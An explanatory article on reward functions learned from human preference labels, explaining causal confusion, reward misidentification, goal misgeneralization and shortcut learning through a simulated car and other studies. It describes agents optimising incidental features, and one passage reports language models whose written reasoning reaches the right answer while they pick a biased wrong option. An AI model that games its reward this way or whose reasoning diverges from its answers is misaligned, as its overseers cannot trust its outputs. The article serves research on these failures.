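# Learned rewards that pick up incidental features, and when they still help the agent

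## How a reward function is learned from recorded behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In a board game or an arcade game, the designer can take the reward from the rules. Most other tasks have no built-in score, and writing one is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that must clean a table or scramble an egg. Researchers therefore often fit a reward function to data, usually people's judgements about which of two recorded runs went better, and train the agent on that function.

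A reward function learned from recorded behaviour can reward features that merely accompany success. A robot generally faces a door as it approaches it, so a reward function fitted to successful runs may reward the robot for facing doors. This extra reward may be harmless or even help the robot learn faster, but it may also lead the robot to stand still facing the door instead of going to it.

### A car that must drive to a goal

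In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) built a small simulated world where a car must drive to a goal without hitting any of four obstacles. The obstacles never move, and the car always starts from the same spot, facing the same way, but the goal appears somewhere new in each run.

The state describes the situation at one moment. For the car it consists of nine numbers: two for its position, two for its orientation, two for its velocity, the distance to the goal, the bearing of the goal (zero when the car points straight at it), and a one or a zero for whether the car is touching an obstacle. An action is a throttle setting and a steering angle. A run lasts 200 steps, and its recorded sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory.

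The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It is usually probabilistic, giving a probability for each action in each state. The policy and the physics of the environment together determine how likely each trajectory is (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). When training changes the policy, it also changes which states the agent encounters.

A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action. Bewley and Lecue wrote one for the car by hand:

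$$R(s_t, a_t) = -0.05\,d_t - 0.1\,c_t + [d_t < 2]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $d_t$ is the distance to the goal, and $c_t$ is 1 while the car touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The bracket equals 1 when the distance is below 2 and 0 otherwise. A car that is not touching an obstacle receives −0.5 per step when it is ten units from the goal and 0.95 when it is one unit away. This function is the true reward of the task because it expresses what the designers want.

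The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. A car that sat ten units from the goal for all 200 steps would have a return of −100. Training algorithms usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Bewley and Lecue set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories the policy is likely to produce.

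The reward formula does not include the car's bearing, so at any given spot the car receives the same reward whether it faces the goal or away from it.

### Fitting a reward, then training on it

When nobody has written a formula for the reward, a person can still watch two trajectories and pick the better one. This judgement is called a preference label, and Christiano and colleagues showed that a modest number of these labels can replace a written reward. In their procedure, a program first fits a reward function to the labels. This function is called the learned reward, or reward model. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the learned reward, as if the environment had supplied it.

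Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to compare clips of one or two seconds. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each task required between half an hour and five hours of the contractors' time. In these experiments, the reward was learned while the agent trained, so the agent's latest behaviour kept supplying new clips. Researchers call this the online setting. In the offline setting, they collect all the labels for a fixed set of trajectories, freeze the learned reward and only then train the agent, so nobody is there to object if the new agent does something that no recorded trajectory contains.

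In many experiments, the human labeller is replaced by an oracle, a program that uses the true reward to label the trajectory with the higher return as the better one. The agent has no access to the true reward, but researchers use it to score the finished agent, which they could not do in a task where the reward is unknown.

Fitting a reward to labels requires a rule that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. For two trajectories $\tau^1$ and $\tau^2$ it reads:

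$$\hat P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The left side is the predicted probability that the judge prefers $\tau^1$ to $\tau^2$. The learned reward is $\hat r$, where the hat marks an estimate, and $s^1_t$ and $a^1_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ of the first trajectory. Each sum over the steps of a trajectory gives its predicted return. The exponential function, $\exp$, turns any return into a positive number.

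Dividing the numerator and denominator of the fraction by the numerator shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the two predicted returns. A difference of zero gives a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

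The program adjusts $\hat r$, typically a neural network, to make the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\tau^1, \tau^2, \mu) \in \mathcal{D}} \Big[\mu(1) \log \hat P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) + \mu(2) \log \hat P(\tau^2 \succ \tau^1)\Big]$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ contains the labelled pairs, and $\mu$ is the label for each pair. If the judge chose the first trajectory, $\mu(1)$ is 1 and $\mu(2)$ is 0; for a tie, both are one half. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the learned reward scores the preferred trajectory 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower.

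Christiano and colleagues modified the Bradley–Terry model to allow for a 10 per cent chance that the judge answers at random. Bewley and Lecue used an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which has a bell curve instead of Bradley–Terry's exponential. They say the two often behave much the same in practice. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still uses the basic Bradley–Terry formula with the same loss, and Lambert gives the version for language models, in which a whole written response receives a single score.

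Researchers can also infer a reward from demonstrations using inverse reinforcement learning, which means searching for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal.

The loss measures how well the predicted returns account for the labels on already recorded trajectories, but the learned reward is used to train an agent. A function can therefore predict the labels almost perfectly and still be a bad reward to train on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the learned reward as a surrogate that researchers tacitly assume to have the same best policy as the true reward, and warns that the mismatch between fitting and use may lead to inferior policies.

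### Incidental features and causal confusion

A car that reaches its goal has usually turned to face it and driven towards it over the last stretch. Trajectories with favourable labels therefore contain many steps in which the car faces the goal, although the true reward function gives no reward for this. Facing the goal is an incidental feature, meaning a property of states or actions that accompanies success in the data but is not part of the true reward. In one experiment by Bewley and Lecue, the learned reward was higher when the car faced the goal, and in another it was higher when the car faced away.

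Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on a feature that correlates with the outcome in the data but does not cause it. The term comes from imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's actions without using a reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the recorded driving very well by braking whenever the light is on. This is useless on the road, because the light comes on only after the network has braked. When the dashboard is masked, the network learns to brake for pedestrians.

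The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also cite earlier results from a realistic driving simulator. A network that received the car's recent path as an extra input predicted held-out expert driving better than one without it, but when driving, it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other network. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes this problem as a continuing hazard of imitation learning and notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one instance transfers to another.

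*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applies the dashboard example to rewards. In this version, the learned function rewards braking while the light is on, and the error passes to any agent that trains on it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of the problem in learning from preferences. It uses the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has low error on held-out labels, but an agent that optimises it performs poorly under the true reward.

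### Two separate questions

That definition combines two faults: the learned reward is not the one the designer meant, and the agent trained on it performs badly, as scored by the true reward. These faults can occur together, separately or not at all.

| | The agent performs well | The agent performs badly |
|---|---|---|
| **The reward is the intended one** | In a maze by Bewley and Lecue, the highest learned reward covers almost exactly the area with food, and the agent learns to go there. | An agent that receives reward only for collecting a coin runs past the coin once it lies in a new place. |
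| **The reward is not the intended one** | In a grid world by Michaud and colleagues, the learned reward only registers whether a goal block is visible, and the agent still reaches the goal. | In a task by Tien and colleagues, a robot arm spins instead of reaching for its target, and succeeds in 10 per cent of runs against 83 per cent with the true reward. |

In the grid world, the agent does well because standing on the goal block hides the block from view, so "no block visible" and "goal reached" coincide. This is a case of silent misalignment, in which the learned reward is wrong but the agent trained on it performs well under the training conditions. Performance results hold only for the conditions tested, and a change in the environment can move a system from one column of the table to the other.

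### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

The agent that runs past its coin comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. In their training levels the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. They also tried an end wall that the character could pass through, and the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. It had learned to go right, which during training worked as well as going to the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training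 levels greatly reduced the failure.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that under new conditions the agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish it from a loss of ability. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully around the obstacles, repeatedly incurring penalties.

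An incidental feature is involved here too, as position stands in for the coin and the partner's path for the correct order. But the CoinRun reward was correct on every level, including those with a displaced coin, so inspecting the reward function would have revealed no error. A causally confused reward function is itself wrong, and the better an agent optimises it, the more closely the agent follows the wrong objective. Langosco and colleagues note that the two failures can be distinguished by scoring each agent on the reward it was trained on. A misgeneralizing agent scores poorly, whereas an agent with a misspecified reward scores highly while behaving in a way nobody intended.

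Language models also show goal misgeneralization. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but on a test with shuffled options, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99 per cent of the time and got about 26 per cent right, roughly chance. The same model trained on shuffled options got about 67 per cent right. In about 29 per cent of its answers, the model trained on option A reached the correct number in its written reasoning and then picked a wrong option, so it had kept some of its ability. Some larger models kept solving the problems under the same training, and size alone did not predict which models would fail.

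*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can be present in one system. A car might have a learned reward that is higher when it faces the goal, and a policy that has just learned to steer right because most of the training goals were on that side. Someone watching it drive badly could not tell which of the two to repair. Michaud and colleagues make the same point about training that simply fails, and conclude that one should examine the learned reward directly.

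## How a judgement of a whole trajectory becomes a reward for an incidental feature

A person who compares two runs of the goal-seeking car gives one answer about 400 steps, 200 from each run, but the learned reward has to assign a number to every step. Researchers call this division of one judgement among many steps credit assignment. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a preference label carries at most one bit of information. That bit does not identify which steps led to the judgement. A judge may have chosen a run because the car stopped at the goal, but the label would have been the same if the judge had liked the smooth turn at the start.

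*TrajEvolve* (2026) tests directly which steps mattered in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts through text commands. A program deletes one step from a successful run, replays the others and marks the deleted step as necessary if the task now fails. In one run, deleting the visit to the countertop made it impossible to take a knife, clean it and put it in its place. Four other actions proved unnecessary, which the run's success alone could not have shown. Even this test would not be enough for the car, because turning towards the goal may well be necessary for reaching it, although the designer places no value on the turn itself.

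Judging shorter stretches of behaviour narrows down which actions a judgement could be about. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), credit assignment is harder with preferences over full trajectories than with preferences over short segments. *TraCeS* (2025), a method for estimating the steps at which an agent breaks a safety limit, generally performed worse with one label at the end of each run than with labels at several points along it.

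### How a reward tree divides the credit

Bewley and Lecue trained their car on a reward tree, a reward function that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to each step, such as whether the bearing of the goal exceeds some threshold. Steps with the same answers form a group, called a leaf, and earn the same reward.

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, describe a refined version of the method. It first ignores the individual steps and uses the labels to estimate one return for each trajectory, which is higher for trajectories that win more comparisons. It then calculates the reward of leaf $l$ as follows:

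$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i \frac{g^i}{T^i}\, n_{il}}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

Here $g^i$ is the estimated return of trajectory $i$, $T^i$ is its number of steps, and $n_{il}$ is the number of those steps that fall in leaf $l$. The formula gives each step an equal share of its trajectory's return, $g^i/T^i$, then averages the shares of all steps in the leaf.

Take two trajectories of 10 steps each, a success with an estimated return of 10 and a failure with an estimated return of 0. Every step of the success has a share of 1 and every step of the failure a share of 0. The car faces the goal in 8 steps of the success and in 2 steps of the failure. If the tree has one leaf for facing the goal and one for not facing it, the rewards are:

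$$r_{\text{face}} = \frac{8 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 0}{8 + 2} = 0.8 \qquad r_{\text{not}} = \frac{2 \cdot 1 + 8 \cdot 0}{2 + 8} = 0.2$$

A step facing the goal earns four times as much reward as any other step, although the calculation never used the car's distance from the goal. The returns are 6.8 for the success and 3.2 for the failure, so the reward predicts the label correctly. But a car that stayed at its starting point and faced the goal for all 10 steps would earn 8, more than the car that succeeded. If the failure had also faced the goal for 8 steps, both leaves would have had a reward of 0.5, and facing the goal would have earned nothing extra.

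The tree could instead have tested whether the car is at the goal. Suppose the car spends 4 steps at the goal in the success and crosses it for a single step in the failure. The formula then gives a reward of 0.8 for each step at the goal and 0.4 for each step elsewhere. Bewley and Lecue choose the test with the smallest sum of squared differences between each step's share and the reward of its leaf. The sum is 3.2 for facing the goal and 4.4 for being at the goal, so the tree tests for facing. Facing fits better because the car faces the goal for 8 steps of the success but is at the goal for only 4. Bewley and colleagues also tried choosing the test that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted labels, which improved most of their measures. That method would not settle the choice in this example, because both tests predict the only label correctly.

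Bewley and Lecue defend the equal shares as the weakest available assumption, since nobody can know in advance which steps produced the result. Bewley and colleagues call the formula "ostensibly naïve" but kept it because it had proved more robust than several more sophisticated alternatives.

### The same ambiguity in a linear reward

Averaging is not the only source of the problem. Most methods fit the rewards of individual steps directly with the Bradley–Terry model, and the same ambiguity arises there. Consider a learned reward with two weights:

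$$\hat r(s, a) = w_{\text{face}}\, f(s) + w_{\text{goal}}\, q(s)$$

The function $f$ is 1 when the car faces the goal and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is 1 when the car is at the goal and 0 otherwise. A trajectory with $F$ steps facing the goal and $Q$ steps at the goal has a return of $w_{\text{face}} F + w_{\text{goal}} Q$. In the example above, $F$ is 8 and $Q$ is 4 for the success, and $F$ is 2 and $Q$ is 1 for the failure. Suppose that $F$ is twice $Q$ in every recorded trajectory. The return then becomes:

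$$w_{\text{face}} \cdot 2Q + w_{\text{goal}} \cdot Q = (2 w_{\text{face}} + w_{\text{goal}})\, Q$$

The labels can determine only the sum $2 w_{\text{face}} + w_{\text{goal}}$. If the true reward is 0.5 for each step at the goal and 0 for facing it, this sum is 0.5. The table lists four pairs of weights with that sum and the returns they produce.

| $w_{\text{face}}$ | $w_{\text{goal}}$ | Success: 8 facing, 4 at goal | Short success: 4 facing, 2 at goal | Failure: 2 facing, 1 at goal | Standing still: 10 facing, 0 at goal |
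|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |

All four rewards agree on the recorded kinds of trajectory, even the last, which penalises the car for being at the goal. No recorded trajectory shows a car standing still and facing the goal, so the rewards differ on that case.

Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, leads to the second row. Each labelled pair changes the two weights in proportion to the differences in $F$ and $Q$. These differences are 6 and 3 between the success and the failure, and every other pair has the same ratio. If the weights start at zero, they therefore stay in a two-to-one ratio and end at 0.2 and 0.1. This is also the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. The car gets twice as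 much reward for facing the goal as for being there only because it faces the goal twice as often.

One unusual comparison would change this. Suppose a judge ranks the car that stands still below the short success. The learned reward can agree only if $10 w_{\text{face}}$ is less than $4 w_{\text{face}} + 2 w_{\text{goal}}$, which means that

$$w_{\text{goal}} > 3\, w_{\text{face}}$$

This condition excludes the last three rows of the table. It still allows a nonzero weight on facing down, since weights of 0.09 and 0.32 also satisfy it and have the right sum. But under those weights, standing still no longer earns more than a short visit to the goal.

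Neural networks can also spread credit over steps that did not earn it. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the learned reward along recorded runs of a robot arm closing a box. The curve was almost flat and differed greatly from the true reward. They attribute this to the Bradley–Terry model, under which the preferred run only needs a slightly higher total before the loss "stops pushing the two trajectories apart". This slightly overstates the effect, because the push weakens gradually. It is proportional to $1 - \hat P$, where $\hat P$ is the predicted probability of the correct label, so it falls from 0.5 when the totals are equal to 0.05 when the preferred run's total is 3 higher, regardless of which steps produced the difference.

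With 100 labels, the standard method closed the box in 1.6 per cent of attempts. Gao and colleagues raised this to 46.8 per cent by giving more weight to steps that resembled an expert demonstration. For opening a drawer, however, the standard method already succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts, so better credit assignment could add little.

### Why more labels and held-out tests do not help

If every new trajectory also has twice as many steps facing the goal as at the goal, a million further labels will measure the sum $2 w_{\text{face}} + w_{\text{goal}}$ more precisely and leave its division as uncertain as before. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that the true reward is linear in known features and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.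 With high probability, the error of the fitted weights then satisfies

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big((\hat\theta - \theta^\star) \cdot \Delta_i\big)^2} \;\le\; C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ holds the fitted weights and $\theta^\star$ the true ones. The number of features is $d$, the number of comparisons is $n$, the permitted probability of failure is $\delta$, and $C$ is a constant. The vector $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the summed features of the two trajectories in pair $i$. The right side shrinks as $n$ grows, but the left side measures errors only along the feature differences that occur in the data.

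In the example, every $\Delta_i$ is a multiple of (2, 1). The fitted weights (0.2, 0.1) differ from the true weights (0, 0.5) by (0.2, −0.4). The dot product of this error with (2, 1) is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the left side is zero even though the fitted reward is wrong. Zhu and colleagues also construct cases in which a policy that is optimal for the best-fitting reward falls short by at least 0.1 in expectation under the true reward, however many comparisons there are.

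Hwang and colleagues tested the effect of more labels in a simulation where a robot arm must handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube always had the same colour for a given task. A reward model trained on picking up the larger cube correctly predicted 98 per cent of the labels on pairs like those in training, but only 54 per cent when the colours were swapped. When the model received camera images instead of measurements, swapping the colours reduced its accuracy from 83 to 17 per cent, so it usually judged by colour. The correlation did less damage when the task was to push the larger cube, where accuracy with measurements as input fell only from 100 to 99 per cent.

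Hwang and colleagues then varied the number of labels for a model trained on picking and placing together. Its accuracy on picking with swapped colours was 57 per cent with 200 labels per task and 69 per cent with 2,000. On placing, accuracy rose from 67 to 82 per cent with 1,000 labels, then fell to 77 per cent with 2,000.

Researchers normally check a reward model on held-out labels, which they did not use for fitting. This check detects a model that has memorised its training pairs, but it cannot detect reliance on an incidental feature if the held-out trajectories come from the same source and contain the same correlation. All four rewards in the table would have identical held-out accuracy and loss.

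Tien and colleagues found such errors with 52,326 labels per task. In three robot tasks, the learned rewards' accuracy on held-out labels ranged from 93 per cent to 97 or 98 per cent, yet all three led to poor policies. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. The learned reward relied on the signed difference in position between the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. The signed difference is negative on one side of the mouth and positive on the other. Most recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, where the two measures rise and fall together.

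### What unlimited comparisons would determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask which reward functions would remain possible given infinitely many labels, assuming the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and cover every possible trajectory. The answer depends on what the judges compare.

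If judges compare trajectory fragments of any length, starting anywhere, their labels determine the reward of every transition (a state, an action and the next state) that can occur. Judges could then compare a single step facing the goal with a single step facing away, and their lack of preference would show that facing the goal has no value.

Even unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories from the start cannot determine the rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach, or detect a bonus that cancels out over the trajectory. An example is a bonus for turning towards the goal that the agent loses when it turns away. Such a bonus changes every return by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. A reward for every step spent facing the goal does not cancel out, so unlimited comparisons would reveal it. The ambiguity in the example of the car therefore comes from the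 missing trajectories, especially those in which the car faces the goal without reaching it.

Skalse and colleagues also find that noisy labels can be more informative than perfect ones. An oracle always ranks the short success above the car that stands still, which gives only the inequality $w_{\text{goal}} > 3 w_{\text{face}}$. Judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true weights would choose the short success 73 per cent of the time, because the two true returns differ by 1. This percentage gives the equation $2 w_{\text{goal}} - 6 w_{\text{face}} = 1$. Combined with $2 w_{\text{face}} + w_{\text{goal}} = 0.5$, it gives weights of exactly 0 for facing and 0.5 for being at the goal.

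Real data do not meet these conditions. Datasets are finite, judges see few of the possible trajectories, and people's choices may reflect the reward they expect later as well as the reward already collected. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments, because most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities about the reward.

### Why training favours frequent and easily read features

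When several rewards fit the labels equally well, the training process determines which one is learned. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward means classifying pairs by which trajectory is better, so research on classifiers is relevant, although most of it uses images or artificial data.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the most frequent features in a dataset can prevent a network from learning rarer ones that are equally informative, which they called gradient starvation. According to *Gradient Starvation* (2020), this happens because an example contributes little to further training once the network classifies it correctly with one feature, so too little signal remains for learning the others. The shrinking factor $1 - \hat P$ has this effect in reward learning. A network that already separates good runs from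 bad ones by how long the car faces the goal gets little training signal for learning about arrival.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a linear model relies on the incidental feature:

$$\beta_s (2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

Here $\beta_s$ is the strength of the incidental feature, $\beta_c$ is the strength of the real one, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the incidental feature agrees with the label. The real feature always agrees. If the model's weights start at zero, the two sides are proportional to the first changes in the two weights. So when the incidental feature is twice as strong as the real one, its weight changes more at first if it agrees with the label in more than 75 per cent of examples. Later training can correct this because examples in which the features disagree still have a high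 loss, but the car's data contain no such examples.

A less reliable feature can dominate if a network can extract it more easily. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated data with a real feature that predicted the label 90 per cent of the time and a less accurate shortcut. When the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time but had 64 times the amplitude, networks relied on it more than an ideal classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and slight in linear models. In images containing a circle and a square, a standard vision network favoured the larger shape even when that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably.

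*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an extreme case of this effect, from an experiment that Harshay Shah and colleagues published in 2020. Each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks used only the digit, and altering the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks and several standard remedies made no difference. However, the 2026 paper reports a way to find networks that do use the photograph.

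In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that a small network can behave like this. In their setting, the correct label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, while a third input nearly always matches the label. The network learns the third input first and exponentially fast, and this suppresses learning of the real rule. If exceptions to the shortcut become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on those exceptions tends towards zero, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the real rule without the shortcut. If a fixed share of the examples are exceptions, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the shortcut.

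More data can therefore help, but only if the real rule predicts the labels better than the shortcut does. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The description's length is the number of bits needed to state a rule, plus extra bits for every label the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose the real rule takes 1,000 more bits to state than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per label. It then gives the shorter description once there are more than 10,000 examples. If both rules predict the labels equally well, the shortcut gives the shorter description however many examples there are.

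In tests with coloured handwritten digits, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks switched from one feature to another in the order this account predicts. The account also predicts a switch in the opposite direction when a complicated incidental cue predicts the labels better than the real feature. In that case, a network should learn the cue only when the dataset is large enough.

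## The robot car that was rewarded for facing the goal, and for facing away

The incidental features that a learned reward picks up depend on the trajectories that the judges compare. Bewley and Lecue's simulated car received a higher learned reward for facing its goal in one experiment and for facing away in another, although the task and the true reward were the same.

### Four tasks and two kinds of judge

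Bewley and Lecue used four simulated tasks. Besides driving the car, which they call RoboCar, the tasks were swinging a pendulum upright and balancing it, setting a lunar lander down gently on a pad, and moving through a maze called FoodLava. The maze is a 10-by-10-unit square. Its true reward is 1 per step in the food area in the top right corner, −1 per step in a strip of lava along the left side, and 0 everywhere else.

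For each task, the researchers first trained a pilot agent on the true reward and recorded all its training runs, 1,000 for the car and 400 for the maze, so the recordings include clumsy early runs as well as skilled late ones. In the offline experiments, the judges compared only these recordings. In the online experiments, the judges compared runs of the new agent as it trained on the learned reward.

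The judge was either an oracle or a person. In the offline experiment with people, 62 survey participants watched side-by-side looping videos of pairs of runs and rated which was better on a scale from 0 to 10. Each participant rated ten pairs per task, giving 620 labels per task. The other experiments used 600, roughly an hour's work for one person. In the online experiment with a person, either Bewley or Lecue gave all the labels.

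| Judge | Runs compared | Result for the car | Result for the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The pilot agent's | As good as the pilot | Slightly worse than the pilot |
| 62 participants | The pilot agent's | Sometimes made no move towards the goal | Solved most of the maze but stopped before the food |
| Oracle | The new agent's own | Slightly worse than with the pilot's runs | Slightly better than with the pilot's runs |
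| Bewley or Lecue | The new agent's own | Not tried | Sometimes stopped short of the food; nearly as good as the pilot in a second attempt |

The survey labels worked well for the pendulum and the lander, where the agents did only slightly worse than with oracle labels. The participants had ranked the tasks by how hard they were to judge, and Bewley and Lecue note that this ranking predicted which tasks the agents would succeed at.

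### A reward for facing the goal

In the online experiment with the car, the oracle compared pairs of runs from the agent's first 200 training runs. It gave its labels in 20 batches, one after every ten runs. The first batch had a single label and the last had 59, because the number of possible pairs grows with every new run. The reward then stayed fixed for the remaining 800 runs.

Bewley and Lecue repeated this five times and examined the reward from one repeat, whose reward tree had 14 leaves by run 200. The tree gave the car more reward for being close to the goal and for facing it. Deviations to the left and to the right lowered the reward almost equally. The true reward does not depend on the car's bearing.

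The online agents still did nearly as well as those trained offline with oracle labels, so the unintended term did not prevent good driving. It is unclear whether the term also helped, because Bewley and Lecue did not train an agent on the same reward with the bearing removed. Comparing the online and offline agents does not settle this, since the two groups learned from different trajectories. Each of the five online agents also had its own reward, and the other four rewards may have treated bearing differently. In a later study of simulated aircraft, Bewley and colleagues suggested that such extra terms could act as useful shaping, meaning reward that guides an agent while it learns.

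### A reward for facing away

The survey labels produced a smaller tree with eight leaves, which Bewley and Lecue print in full. In the table below, height is how far the car is above or below a horizontal line through its starting point, as seen from overhead. The bearing is 0° when the car faces the goal.

| Distance to the goal | Height | Bearing of the goal | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
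| Below 1.16 | Any | Any | 0.613 |
| 1.16 to 5.84 | Any | Any | 0.047 |
| 5.84 or more | 1.68 or more | Any | −0.565 |
| 5.84 or more | Below −1.64 | Any | −0.458 |
| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | 125° or more | 0.254 |
| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | Below −123° | 0.149 |
| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | −123° to −39° | −0.410 |
| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | −39° to 125° | −0.050 |

The distance tests match the task well, since the car earns the most at the goal and a little for being near it. The height tests penalise the car for leaving a corridor about 3.3 units wide while it is far from the goal. Inside the corridor, a distant car loses 0.05 per step by pointing straight at the goal and gains up to 0.254 by facing away from it.

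Bewley and Lecue trace the penalty for leaving the corridor to the car's starting position. Because the car always starts facing right, it reaches goals on the right most easily. In most of the pilot's successful runs, the car drove straight ahead and rarely left the corridor. Steps outside the corridor therefore came mostly from worse runs, so the tree gave them a low reward. Bewley and Lecue say the penalty would not have appeared if the car had started in varied positions or the recordings had been better balanced.

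They attribute the reward for facing away to the obstacles. In many successful runs, the car first turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, then turned back and drove quickly to the goal. In many failed runs, it drove straight at the goal, hit an obstacle and stayed stuck for many steps. A step in which the car was far from the goal and facing it was therefore more likely to come from a failed run than a successful one.

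Time spent stuck has a large effect because the tree credits every step of a run equally. Suppose each step of a successful run counts as 1 and each step of a failed run counts as 0. While far from the goal, the successful car faces it for 18 steps and faces away for 12. The failed car faces the goal for 196 steps, most of them against an obstacle, and faces away for 4. The average is then 18/214, or 0.08, for facing the goal and 12/16, or 0.75, for facing away. The successful car also faces the goal on its final approach, but this comparison excludes those steps because the tree has already put steps near the goal in separate leaves.

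A test for touching an obstacle would have fitted the task better, and the car's state includes that information. Bewley and Lecue are not sure why the tree did not use it, but suspect that the participants did not penalise collisions consistently. They also could not explain the threshold at −39° and attributed it to chance. They attributed the thresholds at 125° and −123° to a regular feature of the task because the two are nearly symmetrical.

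The tree's statistics give some reason to distrust the rewards for facing away. The standard deviation of the credit in a leaf measures how much the runs passing through it differed in quality. At the goal, it was 0.159, well below the reward of 0.613. In the two leaves for facing away, it was 0.494 and 0.556, about twice the rewards or more, so these leaves mixed steps from good and bad runs.

### What the car did with this reward

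Agents trained on the survey reward sometimes drove to the goal, but at other times they made no move towards it and seemed only to stay in the corridor. Bewley and Lecue followed one agent through its 1,000 training runs. By run 50, it had learned to avoid the penalties outside the corridor. This limited its exploration, and it mostly settled for the moderate rewards for facing away from the goal. The time it spent at the goal increased until about run 700 and then fell.

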